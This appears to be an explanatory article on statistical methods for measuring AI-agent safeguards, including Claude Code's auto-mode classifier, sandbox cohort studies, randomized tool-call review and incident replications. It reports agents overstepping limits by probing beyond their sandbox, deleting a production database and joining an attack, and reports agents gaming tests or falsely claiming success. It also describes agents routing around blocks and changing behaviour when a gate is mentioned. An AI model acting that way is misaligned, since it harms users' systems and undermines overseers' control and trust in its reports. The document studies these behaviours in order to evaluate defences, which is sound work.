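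Auto mode may come closer to this situation as more people keep the new default. Some of the remaining users of manual approval will have special reasons for using it. For example, the automatic default does not apply to organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If all hospitals use manual approval and nearly everyone else uses auto mode, researchers can't use the records to separate the effect of the mode from the effect of working in a hospital.

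Harm may also be too rare for a holdout of practical size, and emulation does not solve this. To compare two equal groups with harm risks p₁ and p₂, the number of sessions needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If a safeguard halves the risk from 1 in 100,000 sessions to 1 in 200,000, then n is about 4.7 million sessions per group. The company would expect about 47 harmful sessions without the safeguard and 24 with it. When harm is rare, detecting a halving always takes about 47 harmful sessions in the unprotected group, so an outcome ten times as common needs only about 470,000 sessions per group.

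An emulation usually needs more sessions than a randomized trial, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. That size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each session's weight. In the invented data on experts and novices, 800 of the 1,000 sessions with the safeguard had a weight of 1.25 and 200 had a weight of 5, so their effective sample size is 2,000² / 6,250 = 640. With weights like these, an emulation would need more than 7 million sessions instead of the 4.7 million.

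Studying the change of default would take even more sessions. If the change moved 40% of accounts into auto mode and halved their risk, the average risk would fall by only 20%. A simple comparison would then need about 35 million sessions per group. Difference-in-differences must also allow for chance variation in the earlier period, so it would need about 75 million sessions in each of its four cells. A company could study less severe harm instead, but it would have to assume that the safeguard prevents mild and severe harm to a similar degree. Randomizing steps within agent runs can provide more comparisons per run, but it changes what the study measures.

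### What the logs must record

These analyses need several kinds of records:

- the permission mode at every moment of a session
- the versions of Claude Code, the agent's model, the classifier's model and its rules
- the decision the classifier would have made about each action when it was off
- harm that people discover after the session

Claude Code can export telemetry to a customer's own monitoring system in a standard format, OpenTelemetry. Anthropic added the permission mode and the classifier's verdict to the exported records of tool decisions on October 15, and the user's plan on November 3. Earlier exports lack these fields, so they are a poor basis for studying the August change, though Anthropic's internal records may be fuller. On October 21, Anthropic also added an event for every action that a safeguard stopped or sent back to the user. It withdrew the event on October 27,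 so a study that used it to count interventions would have six days of data.

Whether telemetry is missing can depend on the mode. In September, Claude Code started under manual approval if it did not fetch feature flags, the settings that Anthropic controls remotely. Turning off telemetry also stops Claude Code from fetching these flags. Some privacy-conscious people therefore used manual approval and left no records, so the manual users in the logs are not representative of all manual users.

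The log has to record more than Claude Code's version number. The classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but it can fall back to another model, and since October 16 users have been able to choose the model themselves. The wording of refusals may also matter. From version 2.1.281 until October 7, Claude Code told the agent that a refusal covered the outcome it was trying to achieve as well as the exact command. This may have discouraged workarounds, so the same block could have had different consequences after October 7. Some sessions now send actions to Anthropic's servers for review, and the rules there could change without an update on the user's computer, so the log has to include the server's version too.

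A company can learn what the classifier would have decided by running it silently during manual sessions, as in the German screening study. Suppose that in a million such sessions it would have blocked 5,000 actions. Users refused 700 of them, and 20 of the 4,300 that ran caused serious harm. Auto mode might have prevented up to 20 harms that manual approval let through, but possibly fewer, because an agent can find another route to the same harm after a block.

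Running the classifier later on old transcripts is less reliable. Before some destructive commands, Claude Code checks whether the project contains unsaved changes and passes the result to the classifier. To reproduce the original decision, the company would need to have stored that result and the rules in force at the time.

Some harm appears only after a session ends. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed agent actions that asked a service to save data, with delays of up to a quarter of a second. They counted 50 successes in 200 runs when they scored each run as it ended, and 200 when they waited for the service to finish. They chose the delays themselves, so the experiment does not show how common the problem is. They propose an "open-effects record" that lists unfinished operations and any lasting changes that could still affect the outcome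 or another run.

A leaked password or a damaged backup could go unnoticed for months. The delay may also differ between the modes. A user who approves each command may notice a bad deletion at once, while someone who left the agent running overnight may not find it for weeks. If follow-up ended after 28 days, auto mode could appear safer because its users had not yet noticed the damage. The extra 90 days in the protocol reduce this bias, and the analyst should report unresolved cases separately instead of counting them as harmless.

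### Agents that affect one another

The protocol assumes that one account's mode does not change the risk of harm in another account. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it is a real possibility when agents share files, databases and passwords. In another experiment by Casheekar and Tangirala, one run asked a shared service to save data, and a second run then used the same service. The first run changed the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs. It never did so when the researchers separated the two runs' data, or reset the service and checked it between runs. They also cite a UK AI Security Institute report about an agent that left behind instructions and files, which later test runs found and used.

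Since early August, Claude Code sessions have been able to message each other, sometimes on Claude's own initiative. Treating each account as one unit keeps messages between a user's sessions within that unit, but colleagues' agents may still work on the same systems.

Suppose serious harm would affect 40 in 100,000 accounts if everyone used manual approval and 20 if everyone used auto mode. Half of each account's risk comes from its own agents and half from colleagues' agents. In teams where half the members use each mode, the risks are:

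- under manual approval: 20 + 15 = 35
- in auto mode: 10 + 15 = 25

The 15 is the average risk from colleagues, half of whom use auto mode and half manual mode. The study finds a difference of 10 between auto and manual users, although moving everyone to auto mode would prevent 20. Manual users get some of the benefit of their colleagues' safeguard, so the comparison makes the safeguard look weaker than it is.

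Interference can also make auto mode look better than it is. If the classifier stops an agent from changing a shared database, its user might ask a colleague to do it, and the colleague's agent might make the same change under manual approval. The harm then counts against manual approval, though the task began in auto mode.

A better trial would randomize whole organizations, and its observational emulation would compare organizations that adopted auto mode with similar ones that did not. This keeps most shared systems within one group but sharply reduces independent evidence. Anthropic reports that the health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. If the correlation in harm between any two colleagues were only 0.01, those 550 people would provide about as much information as 85 unrelated users (550 / (1 + 549 × 0.01)).

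## A cohort study with AI agents as its subjects

*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) treats the agent as the subject, rather than the user's account as in the protocol for Claude Code. Colditz has co-written several papers about the Nurses' Health Study, the cohort behind the early hormone findings, and the preprint applies the same kind of design to software. It treats the underlying model like genes, the number of completed tasks like age, and an agent's habits as exposures, like smoking in people.

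### Two cohorts in a sandbox

The agents worked in a sandbox made to resemble an ordinary computer. They all received the same epidemiological data-analysis tasks, with synthetic data, in the same order. Each had a shell, a code interpreter and a notebook that kept its notes between tasks. The records are the sandbox's logs, so they describe how agents behaved in a laboratory rather than in a product in use. Each study used nine models from five developers, chosen roughly according to the developers' shares of real use.

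| | Safety study | Reliability study |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 200 | 106 |
| Tasks | 18 each, 3,600 in all | 20 each, 2,120 in all |
| Exposure | Curiosity: opening a file in the task folder that the assignment did not require | Checking: how often, in earlier tasks, the agent examined the data before choosing an analytical rule |
| Adverse outcome | Probing: acting beyond the task folder | A wrong or missing answer |
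| Tasks with the outcome | 641 (18%) | 631 (30%) |

Probing is a broad category that covers looking into other directories, inspecting the system, attempting restricted actions and using private information found outside the folder. An attempt counts even if the sandbox blocks it, so the outcome can occur without causing harm.

A rule-based program scored every command, and a separate language model rated every task. In the safety study, the two agreed on curiosity in 98.9% of tasks and on probing in 98.4%. A human reviewer checked 50 tasks and agreed with the program each time, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. Anthropic's harm grader had a harder task, because whether a user wanted an action is less clear-cut than whether a file lies outside a folder.

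Of the 200 agents, 72 probed, and they did so in about half of their tasks (641 of 1,296). After opening an unnecessary file, an agent had 1.96 times the odds of probing later in the same task as agents that had never opened one.

### The regression

The safety analysis is a logistic regression. In outline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (curious earlier in this task) + b₂ × (curious only in earlier tasks) + terms for the model, the task and the command number

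Here p is the probability that an agent probes at the next command, given that it has not yet probed in this task. The odds ratio is exp(b₁), so b₁ is about 0.67. If an agent that had never been curious had a 1% chance of probing at some command, a comparable curious agent would have a chance of about 1.9%. Statisticians call p a discrete-time hazard. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites two studies that fitted such hazards for a different event, using tens of thousands of agent runs.

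This design avoids the aspirin analyst's mistake. If an agent opens an unnecessary file at command 6 and looks into another directory at command 11, the first six commands count as time before the exposure and the next five as time after it. Follow-up then ends, because looking into the other directory is the task's first probing event.

An agent that probes in one task tends to probe in others, so Jiang and Colditz used generalized estimating equations (GEE) instead of ordinary logistic regression, which would treat each command as independent evidence. In GEE, the analyst makes a working assumption about how one subject's observations are correlated, estimates the coefficients under it, and then calculates standard errors from the residuals, the gaps between observed and predicted outcomes. These "robust" standard errors remain valid in large samples even if the working assumption is wrong.

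Jiang and Colditz assumed no correlation, which gives the same coefficients as ordinary logistic regression. The robust standard errors combine each agent's residuals before squaring them. When an agent probes more than predicted in task after task, its residuals add up instead of canceling out, which widens the confidence interval.

Suppose the 641 tasks with probing were divided as evenly as possible among the 72 agents that probed. Two tasks by the same agent would then have a correlation of about 0.35. Correcting for this, the 3,600 tasks would be equivalent to 3,600 / (1 + 17 × 0.35), or about 520, independent tasks for estimating how common probing is.

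### The preventable fraction

Jiang and Colditz estimate that 25% of the probing was potentially preventable, meaning that it would not have happened without the curiosity. Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes*, give a standard formula for this kind of figure:

preventable fraction = (share of cases that were exposed) × (RR − 1) / RR

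RR is the risk ratio after adjustment for confounding. With an RR of 1.96, the last part of the formula is 0.96 / 1.96 = 0.49. A fraction of 25% implies that about 51% of the probing events (0.25 / 0.49), or 327 of the 641, came after curiosity in the same task. If curiosity had not raised the risk, 327 / 1.96 = 167 of these would still have happened. The other 160, which are 25% of the 641, would not have.

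This back-calculation is approximate because 1.96 is a ratio of odds at a single command. Over 20 commands, per-command chances of 1% and 1.94% give cumulative risks of 18% and 32%, a ratio of only 1.78. With that ratio, 57% of the events would have to follow curiosity to produce the 25%. Talbot and colleagues warn that a similar substitution biases many published fractions.

### Which intervention?

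The calculation assumes the extra risk is removed without specifying how. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues that a preventable fraction means little without a specified intervention that would lower the risk of the exposed to that of the unexposed and change nothing else.

Different ways of stopping an agent from opening unnecessary files would probably have different effects. A developer could train the model to explore less, which might reduce both curiosity and probing. If a company instead deleted the unnecessary files from the folder, an agent looking for a missing definition might search outside the folder sooner, which would increase probing. A rule that blocked the files might have the same result. The 25% is not an estimate of the effect of any of these changes.

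Some epidemiologists reject demands like Levine's. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that such a demand would prevent researchers from calling obesity or high blood pressure a cause, and would limit epidemiologists to studying interventions. This objection is a reasonable defense of research into why agents probe, but it doesn't help a company choose a safeguard, because the company's question is about an intervention.

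Even a successful intervention might not lower an agent's risk to that of an agent that was never curious. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* makes this point about former smokers. An agent's notebook could have a similar lasting effect, since it may still describe what the agent found in earlier tasks. The paper recommends "impact fractions", which estimate the result of a realistic change in exposure. Jiang and Colditz's estimate for checking is closer to an impact fraction, because it is for a scenario in which agents check as often as the top quarter do.

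Unlike curiosity, a stated limit on a task is an intervention that researchers can specify exactly, because they can add or remove the sentence that states it without changing anything else. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark for unauthorized actions on harmless tasks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing the sentence that stated the authorized scope raised the rate of such actions on Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%.

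### Failed commands as a common cause

An earlier error could cause both curiosity and probing. Suppose a command fails because a column has an unexpected name. The agent opens other files in the folder to find out why, and when these don't help, it looks in other directories. The curiosity comes before the probing, but the failed command caused both.

Agents do respond to difficulty in this way. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 user-reported issues with coding tools in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* They found that agents unable to complete a task often modified the environment, suppressed errors or claimed success without support, when they should have stopped. User reports can't show how common this is, because users don't report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

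In an invented set of 1,000 tasks, a command fails early in 300 of them. Agents are curious in 70% of the tasks with an early failure and in 30% of the others. In this example, curiosity has no effect on probing.

| | Curious | Of these, probed | Not curious | Of these, probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command failed | 210 | 84 (40%) | 90 | 36 (40%) |
| None failed | 210 | 21 (10%) | 490 | 49 (10%) |
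| All | 420 | 105 (25%) | 580 | 85 (14.7%) |

The odds ratio in the last row is 1.94, and the "preventable" fraction is 23%. Both are close to the published figures, even though preventing curiosity would not prevent any probing.

Adjusting for the model, the task and the command number does not solve this, since two agents with the same model can reach the same point in the same task, one after an error and one without. Jiang and Colditz recorded the results of commands and plan to release the full logs on publication, so another analyst could solve it by adding earlier failures to the regression. Curiosity can also lead to failures, such as when an agent tries to use a file it didn't need. The analyst would then need weights, as with the women who stopped hormones because of chest pain.

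The notebook is another possible common cause. An agent that finds something useful outside the folder in task 3 may write down its location and go straight there in task 4. Some of the 641 events may therefore repeat an earlier discovery.

### Time zero and the comparison group

Follow-up starts at the first command of each task, which is a clear time zero for probing but a less clear one for curiosity, which can begin at any command. At every command, a target trial would start a new comparison between agents that open an unnecessary file and similar agents that don't. The regression instead pools all the commands after an agent opened the file, so an effect that lasted only two commands would look weaker than it was.

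The larger problem is the comparison with agents that have never been curious. An agent that opens one unnecessary file in task 1 leaves that group permanently. By task 10, the group contains only agents that have passed up every opportunity for nine tasks, and these agents may explore less both inside and outside the folder. The comparison is then mostly between different agents. Comparing an agent's curious tasks with its own later tasks without curiosity would remove these lasting differences, but Jiang and Colditz put those later tasks in a separate category, like that of former smokers.

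A per-command ratio also leaves out task length. If reading extra files makes a task twice as long, the agent has about twice as many opportunities to probe, even if the risk at each command stays the same.

The order of events is simpler in the reliability study, where checking in earlier tasks comes before the answer to the next one. But that exposure describes an agent's habits, while a safeguard that forced a check before each analysis would act within the current task, and its effect could be quite different.

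### Agents that share a model

The robust standard errors are calculated as if the 200 agents were independent, although they run on only nine models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated runs of one model may be independent draws from its possible outputs, but are not independent in the way that different people are. Treating the runs as different people makes confidence intervals too narrow.

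*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured both kinds of dependence, using 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that require a rough numerical estimate. Within a single question, the errors of two copies of a model were almost uncorrelated. Across questions, their errors had a correlation of 0.906, because copies of a model tend to be wrong about the same questions and by similar amounts. Thirty copies are therefore equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent estimators.

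Jiang and Colditz's agents varied more than that. In the reliability study, 19% of pairs of agents with the same model differed in whether they got a task right. At a 30% error rate, 42% of pairs of independent agents would differ (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so the implied correlation is 1 − 19/42, or about 0.55. With 12 agents per model, each group would provide as much information as about 1.7 independent agents, and all nine groups together as much as about 15.

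The unit that counts as one subject therefore depends on the claim. For a claim about these nine models on these tasks, it is defensible to count each agent as a subject, provided that the regression accounts for each model's particular difficulties with each task. Separate terms for model and task would not account for them. For a claim about AI agents in general, the number of subjects is closer to nine. It may be lower, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors.

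*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) recommends adjusting for groups if the researchers sampled whole groups or assigned the treatment to whole groups. Jiang and Colditz chose models first, then created agents from them, so anyone generalizing to other models should adjust standard errors for grouping by model. If a later study assigned a safeguard separately to each agent and drew conclusions only about the nine models, the agent would be the right unit for calculating standard errors.

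But nine groups are too few for the usual method. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* says GEE generally needs a small-sample correction with fewer than 40 to 50 groups. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, also recommends corrected methods or sensitivity analyses when there are few groups, and asks researchers to report the number of groups and the correlation within them.

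Agents that communicate are even harder to count. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave identical copies of a model short private briefs and let them talk in groups of eight for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire changed more than those of copies that had the same briefs but no conversation. Copies that wrote alone for as long also changed, and the difference between them and the copies that talked could be due to chance, so the effect may come largely from generating a lot of text. But Zheng and colleagues are right to count each group as one observation, because its members had read one another's messages.

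### A version for safeguards

Jiang and Colditz caution that they cannot rule out unmeasured confounding, that their assumptions cannot be tested with the data alone, and that the preventable fractions are not demonstrated effects of an intervention. They also decline to rank the models.

To measure the effect of a safeguard, the study would need to change its exposure to a specific mechanism, such as a warning before an agent leaves its folder, with a log of when it was active. It would also need an outcome that separates attempts from completed actions. Under the present definition, a sandbox that blocked every attempt to leave the folder could appear to have no benefit, because each blocked attempt would still count as probing.

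In a sandbox with synthetic data, researchers could also assign the safeguard at random within each model. The observational design is more useful for deployed agents, but deployed agents get different tasks from different users, so the confounders from the Claude Code protocol apply again. A developer may replace an agent's model while the agent keeps its memory and continues its work, and the researchers would have to decide in advance whether to count it as the same subject.

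## Experiments and replays inside agent runs

Researchers can experiment on an AI agent in ways that doctors rarely or never can with a patient. During a run, which is one attempt by an agent at a task, they can randomize a safeguard again at every step. They can also save a run, return to the same point as often as they like and change one thing. A company that can do such experiments with the safeguard and the harm it cares about doesn't need to emulate a trial.

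### A coin toss at every step

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomized individual decisions within a run. In two of their experiments, software recorded each tool call an agent proposed, along with the history of the run, and then sent the call to another model for review with probability one half. The software randomized each new call separately as the run continued. The design builds on micro-randomized trials, which health researchers use to study small, repeated interventions.

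In an invented example, an agent takes two steps and a reviewer can check either one. Without review at step 1, 60% of runs contain an error by step 2. Review at step 2 halves the risk of harm, from 40% to 20% after an error and from 10% to 5% otherwise. The table covers 2,000 runs without review at step 1. In its upper half, users choose whether to review step 2, reviewing it in 90% of runs with an error and 10% of the others. In its lower half, a coin toss decides whether step 2 is reviewed.

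| | Reviewed | Harmful | Not reviewed | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users choose, error | 1,080 | 216 (20%) | 120 | 48 (40%) |
| Users choose, no error | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 72 (10%) |
| Users choose, all runs | 1,160 | 220 (19%) | 840 | 120 (14%) |
| Coin toss, error | 600 | 120 (20%) | 600 | 240 (40%) |
| Coin toss, no error | 400 | 20 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Coin toss, all runs | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |

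When users choose which runs to review, review seems to raise the risk from 14% to 19%, because they mostly choose runs that have already gone wrong. An analyst could correct this with weights, but only if the log records the errors. When a coin toss decides, the last row is right even if the log records no errors, because every run had the same chance of review. The log also doesn't need to record anything else that makes a step dangerous, including the agent's internal state.

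Unlike the Facebook researchers, who had to estimate each user's probability of seeing an ad, these researchers set the probability themselves. They can choose a value other than one half. For example, a company could randomly review 95% of risky proposals and count each unreviewed one 20 times. It can't review all of them, because positivity requires every proposal to have some chance of going unreviewed.

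### Estimating a rule that nobody ran

The company can also use the same data to estimate the risk of harm under a rule that the experiment never tested. Suppose it wants to review step 2 only, and only after an error. The experiment includes another 2,000 runs with review at step 1, which lowers the share of runs with an error to 20%. Of the 4,000 runs, 1,000 happen to follow the rule: the 600 in the table that had an error and a review, and the 400 that had neither. These 1,000 runs had 120 + 40 = 160 harms, so the estimated risk is 16%, compared with 28% for no review and 8% for review at both steps. The log does have to record errors for this calculation, because the rule depends on them.

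Matching runs to a rule stops working when runs are long. With ten coin tosses, one run in 1,024 would follow a given rule throughout, or about two in an experiment with 2,280 runs. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use structural nested mean models, which estimate the effect of each intervention and correct the outcomes of all the runs, starting from the last decision. In the two-step example:

1. Of all 4,000 runs, 16.5% end in harm.
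2. At step 2, reviewing the runs that had an error but no review would lower this by 4 points. Dropping the reviews of runs without an error would raise it by 1.5. The risk is now 14%.
3. With step 2 following the rule, review at step 1 lowers the risk from 16% to 12%. Half the runs had that review, so removing it adds 2 points and gives 16% again.

In symbols, the expected outcome under a rule π is:

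V(π) = E[Y + Σ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) × b(Hₜ)]

Y is the run's outcome, and Hₜ is its history up to decision t. Aₜ is 1 if the intervention happened at decision t and 0 if it didn't, and π(Hₜ) is 1 if the rule calls for it. b(Hₜ) is the effect of intervening at decision t when later decisions follow the rule.

This uses every run, but the analyst has to model b. In one of the experiments, the model had 24 inputs, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call had failed. If the effect of a review depends on something the model leaves out, the estimate may be wrong and its confidence interval misleading, even though randomization removes confounding.

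The effect of intervening once while later coin tosses continue is simpler to estimate and needs no such model. The team estimated it with a method closely related to the double machine learning in the Facebook study. Because the coin-toss probabilities are known, a poor model of the outcome only makes the estimate less precise. The effect still depends on what happens later in the run. In the example, review at step 1 reduces harm by 9 percentage points (from 21% to 12%) if a coin toss decides whether step 2 is reviewed, and by 12 points (from 28% to 16%) if nobody reviews step 2.

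### Results on three benchmarks

| | τ-bench Retail | ToolSandbox | ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Customer support for a shop | Errands on a simulated phone | Coding problems, half with contradictory tests |
| Agents | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.5 Flash |
| Randomized | Review of proposed tool calls | Review of proposed tool calls | Hostile or neutral note after a failed attempt |
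| Outcome | Task success | Score for meeting the task's requirements | Breaking the rules, for example by editing the tests |
| Runs | 2,280 per agent | 3,096 per agent | 1,218 |

In the shop, review made GPT-5 nano more successful. It clearly helped when the agent cancelled orders or changed the items in them, but not when the agent changed a payment. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data had almost no effect on average, but it helped when the agent looked up account details.

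The team also tested its estimates for untried rules by running nine of them, such as reviewing only calls that fetch order details, 456 times each. The model's estimates and the direct runs both showed a benefit for all nine rules, and the direct result lay inside the model's confidence interval for eight. This is encouraging, but the test could miss a moderate bias. With 456 runs on each side and a success rate near 50%, the direct estimates have a margin of error of about 6 points.

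On the simulated phone, reviewing calls that build a timestamp raised GPT-5 nano's score by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of calls, so two or three intervals would probably exclude zero even if review never helped. They recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial.

In the coding experiment, a hostile note encouraged the agent to cheat. It raised rule-breaking by 3.3 points (0.6 to 6.1) after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth. Random assignment makes each estimate valid for the runs it covers, but the larger second estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the note has more effect after repeated failures. Runs that reach a fifth failure are a selected group, like women who had taken hormones for years without a heart attack. Also, runs that got a neutral note after the first failure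 could still get hostile ones later, which shrinks the first estimate.

None of the three experiments measured how much serious harm a safeguard prevents. A company that randomized steps in its product would have to let some actions run unchecked, and the objections to a randomized holdout could also apply. The company could randomize only low-risk actions, or randomly add an extra review on top of the existing safeguard, but neither would show the effect of removing the safeguard from dangerous actions. Rare harm also remains hard to measure, because a long run contains many randomized steps but only one final outcome.

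### What a log can reveal about a gate it never contained

A company can also use old logs to predict the effect of a safeguard before running it. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents in a sandbox where a second model scored the risk of every proposed action. They defined harm as breaking a fixed rule, such as a ban on changing files outside the workspace. Using logs from runs in which every action went ahead, they asked what would have happened with a gate, which intervenes when an action's risk score is too high.

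If no score in a run exceeds the gate's threshold, the gate changes nothing, so the outcome is the one in the log. If the gate ends the run at the first score above the threshold, the log shows any harm up to that point, provided it records when the harm happened. Using this information in a log of 300 runs, the team could certify that harm would be at most 6.4%, compared with 15.9% without it.

The analyst must also make an assumption about what happens after the gate stops a run. In another test, replaying 1,000 logged runs predicted harm in 3.9% of runs with the gate, and 1,000 live runs with the gate had harm in 3.0%. Both the replayed and live runs ended when the gate stopped them, so neither set shows what a user would do next. In the replay, the gate stopped 37.2% of runs before any harm. If users then finished those jobs some other way and caused harm with probability p, the total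 would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p, or about 10% when p is 16%.

Logs are least informative about a gate that refuses an action and lets the agent try again. The agent in the log never met a refusal, so its later actions don't show how it would respond to one. At one extreme, every agent gives up after a refusal. At the other, every agent with a step left goes on to break the rules. The log is compatible with both, so it gives only a range. Zhao and colleagues tested two such gates on 7,200 logged runs:

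| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Logged runs with an action it would refuse | 1,032 (14%) | 2,929 (41%) |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4 to 34.5% | 10.0 to 45.1% |
| Harm, from the log and restarted runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm, in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

### Restarting from a snapshot

To narrow these ranges, the team restarted runs from snapshots, which are copies of the sandbox. Software took a snapshot before every action with a raised risk score while recording the log. They restored the snapshot from just before the first action that a gate would refuse, gave the agent back its conversation, refused the action and let the run continue with the gate on.

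The strict gate would not have affected 4,271 of the 7,200 runs, so the team took their outcomes from the log, which showed harm in 387. In another 92 runs, the first refusal came at the last step, when the agent could not act again, and 23 of these had already caused harm. The team restarted the other 2,837 runs and found harm in 730. In total, 1,140 runs were harmful, or 15.8%. Treating every refusal as the end of the run would have given 10.0%, because it would have missed about 420 runs in which harm came only after a refusal.

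A confounder can't explain the difference between a run and its restarted copy, since both have the same agent, task and history. The analyst has to assume instead that the restarted run behaves as a live one would. The researchers fixed their predictions before reading the live results, and both were within their preset margin of 1.5 percentage points. They had also decided to approve a gate only if harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%, after allowing for uncertainty. They couldn't decide on either gate from the log alone. Using the restarted runs, they approved the strict gate and rejected the lenient one, as they would have using the live runs.

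The estimates were slightly too low. The 90% confidence intervals for the gap between live and predicted harm were 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points and 0.1 to 1.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Live harm was also higher than predicted in the team's two other comparisons of this kind, though by less. An error of 0.7 points hardly matters when harm is 16%, but it is seven times the rate of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

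Restarting saves model calls if the log already exists. The restarted runs needed 31,706 calls to the agent's model, compared with 204,875 for the full live tests of both gates. But the live tests were larger than necessary. The team calculated afterwards that a live test with about twice as many calls as the restarts would usually have led to the same decisions.

A replay's results can depend heavily on how well the environment is restored. In one experiment, a second agent took over a first agent's unfinished work. It broke the rules in 11.5% of live runs and about 12% of runs from a snapshot, but in 17.8% of runs when it started the same task in a clean workspace. Restoring files is also easier than restoring the services that a deployed agent uses. The team checked only whether the files matched, and in an earlier version of the procedure, all ten attempts to restore a later point in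 a run failed this check. Researchers can't unsend an agent's email to a customer before a second attempt, so they would have to simulate the customer's reply.

Agents can also react to a safeguard before it acts, as the German radiologists may have done. When the prompt mentioned a gate that ends runs, the gate stopped 181 of 400 runs, compared with 153 of 400 when the prompt didn't mention it. A replay of old runs misses this effect. It also provides little information about a new model. When the researchers gave a different model the same inputs, it reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so they would have had to run it from the beginning.

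### Rebuilding real incidents

Outside researchers don't have a company's logs or snapshots, but they can try to rebuild an incident from public reports. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses several AI models to build an offline replication of an incident, usually with a matched control that lacks only the reported cause. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database. In the replication, the project's tests use the production database, and in the control they use a temporary one. After each session, a program checks whether the data survived.

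The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models on them. The models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of sessions with the cause present, and in at most 1% of control sessions. In these main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). The team reports that it reproduced 89% of the replications, but that figure includes later attempts with older or weaker models, more turns or added details.

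Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, differences between types of cause 18%, and differences between models only 2%. This suggests that a company has more to gain from keeping production passwords away from an agent than from switching between current models. But the 2% depends on which five models the team compared. Older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that none of those five repeated. The five also differed widely on single incidents. Overall, they wiped Replit's data in about half of the sessions, but one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions.

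The researchers then changed one element at a time. They used the replications in which each model had most often caused harm:

| Change | Harmful sessions, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after every tool output | 83–98% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
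| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |

The neutral note works like a negative control because it is as long as the full warning but contains nothing relevant. It had little effect, so the warning's benefit comes from its content. But the people who designed the warnings already knew the hazard, whereas a deployed safeguard would have to detect it first. These figures therefore show how much a warning could help if detection were perfect.

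Wang and colleagues also went back to the first harmful step in 208 harmful sessions. They had the same model choose its action at that step again, five times with nothing changed and five times after each of several edits. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. The most common causes were that the task instructions called for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53). In 42 sessions, the agent had seen the hazard and acted anyway, and no edit cut the harm by half.

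In 14 sessions, the model seldom made the same mistake again when the run was repeated unchanged. Without those repeats, almost any edit would have appeared to prevent the mistake. The cohort study of curious agents had no such comparison, so it could not separate the effect of opening an extra file from the effect of an earlier error.

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation used a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Wang and colleagues replicated only the start of this incident, with 70 agents, 35 of which could not finish their task. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted on it. When the file listed a read-only mirror, none did. The reported p-value of 0.0003 depends on treating the agents as independent, although all 35 had read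 the board. If the whole group counts as one observation, as it did for Zheng and colleagues, the evidence is much weaker.

### Questions that need deployment records

Reported incidents don't represent ordinary use. Among the incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for replication, 62 of the 72 that had harmed someone in practice involved no attacker, while 88 of the 89 that researchers had demonstrated on real products did involve one. So the mix of dangers in such a collection depends on who writes the reports. The harm rates of 18 to 33% come from situations that had already gone wrong once, so they don't measure how often an agent causes harm in ordinary use.

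As with the synthetic tests of OpenAI's Auto-review, the missing figure is how often each danger arises:

harm prevented = Σ (frequency of the danger) × (risk without the safeguard − risk with it)

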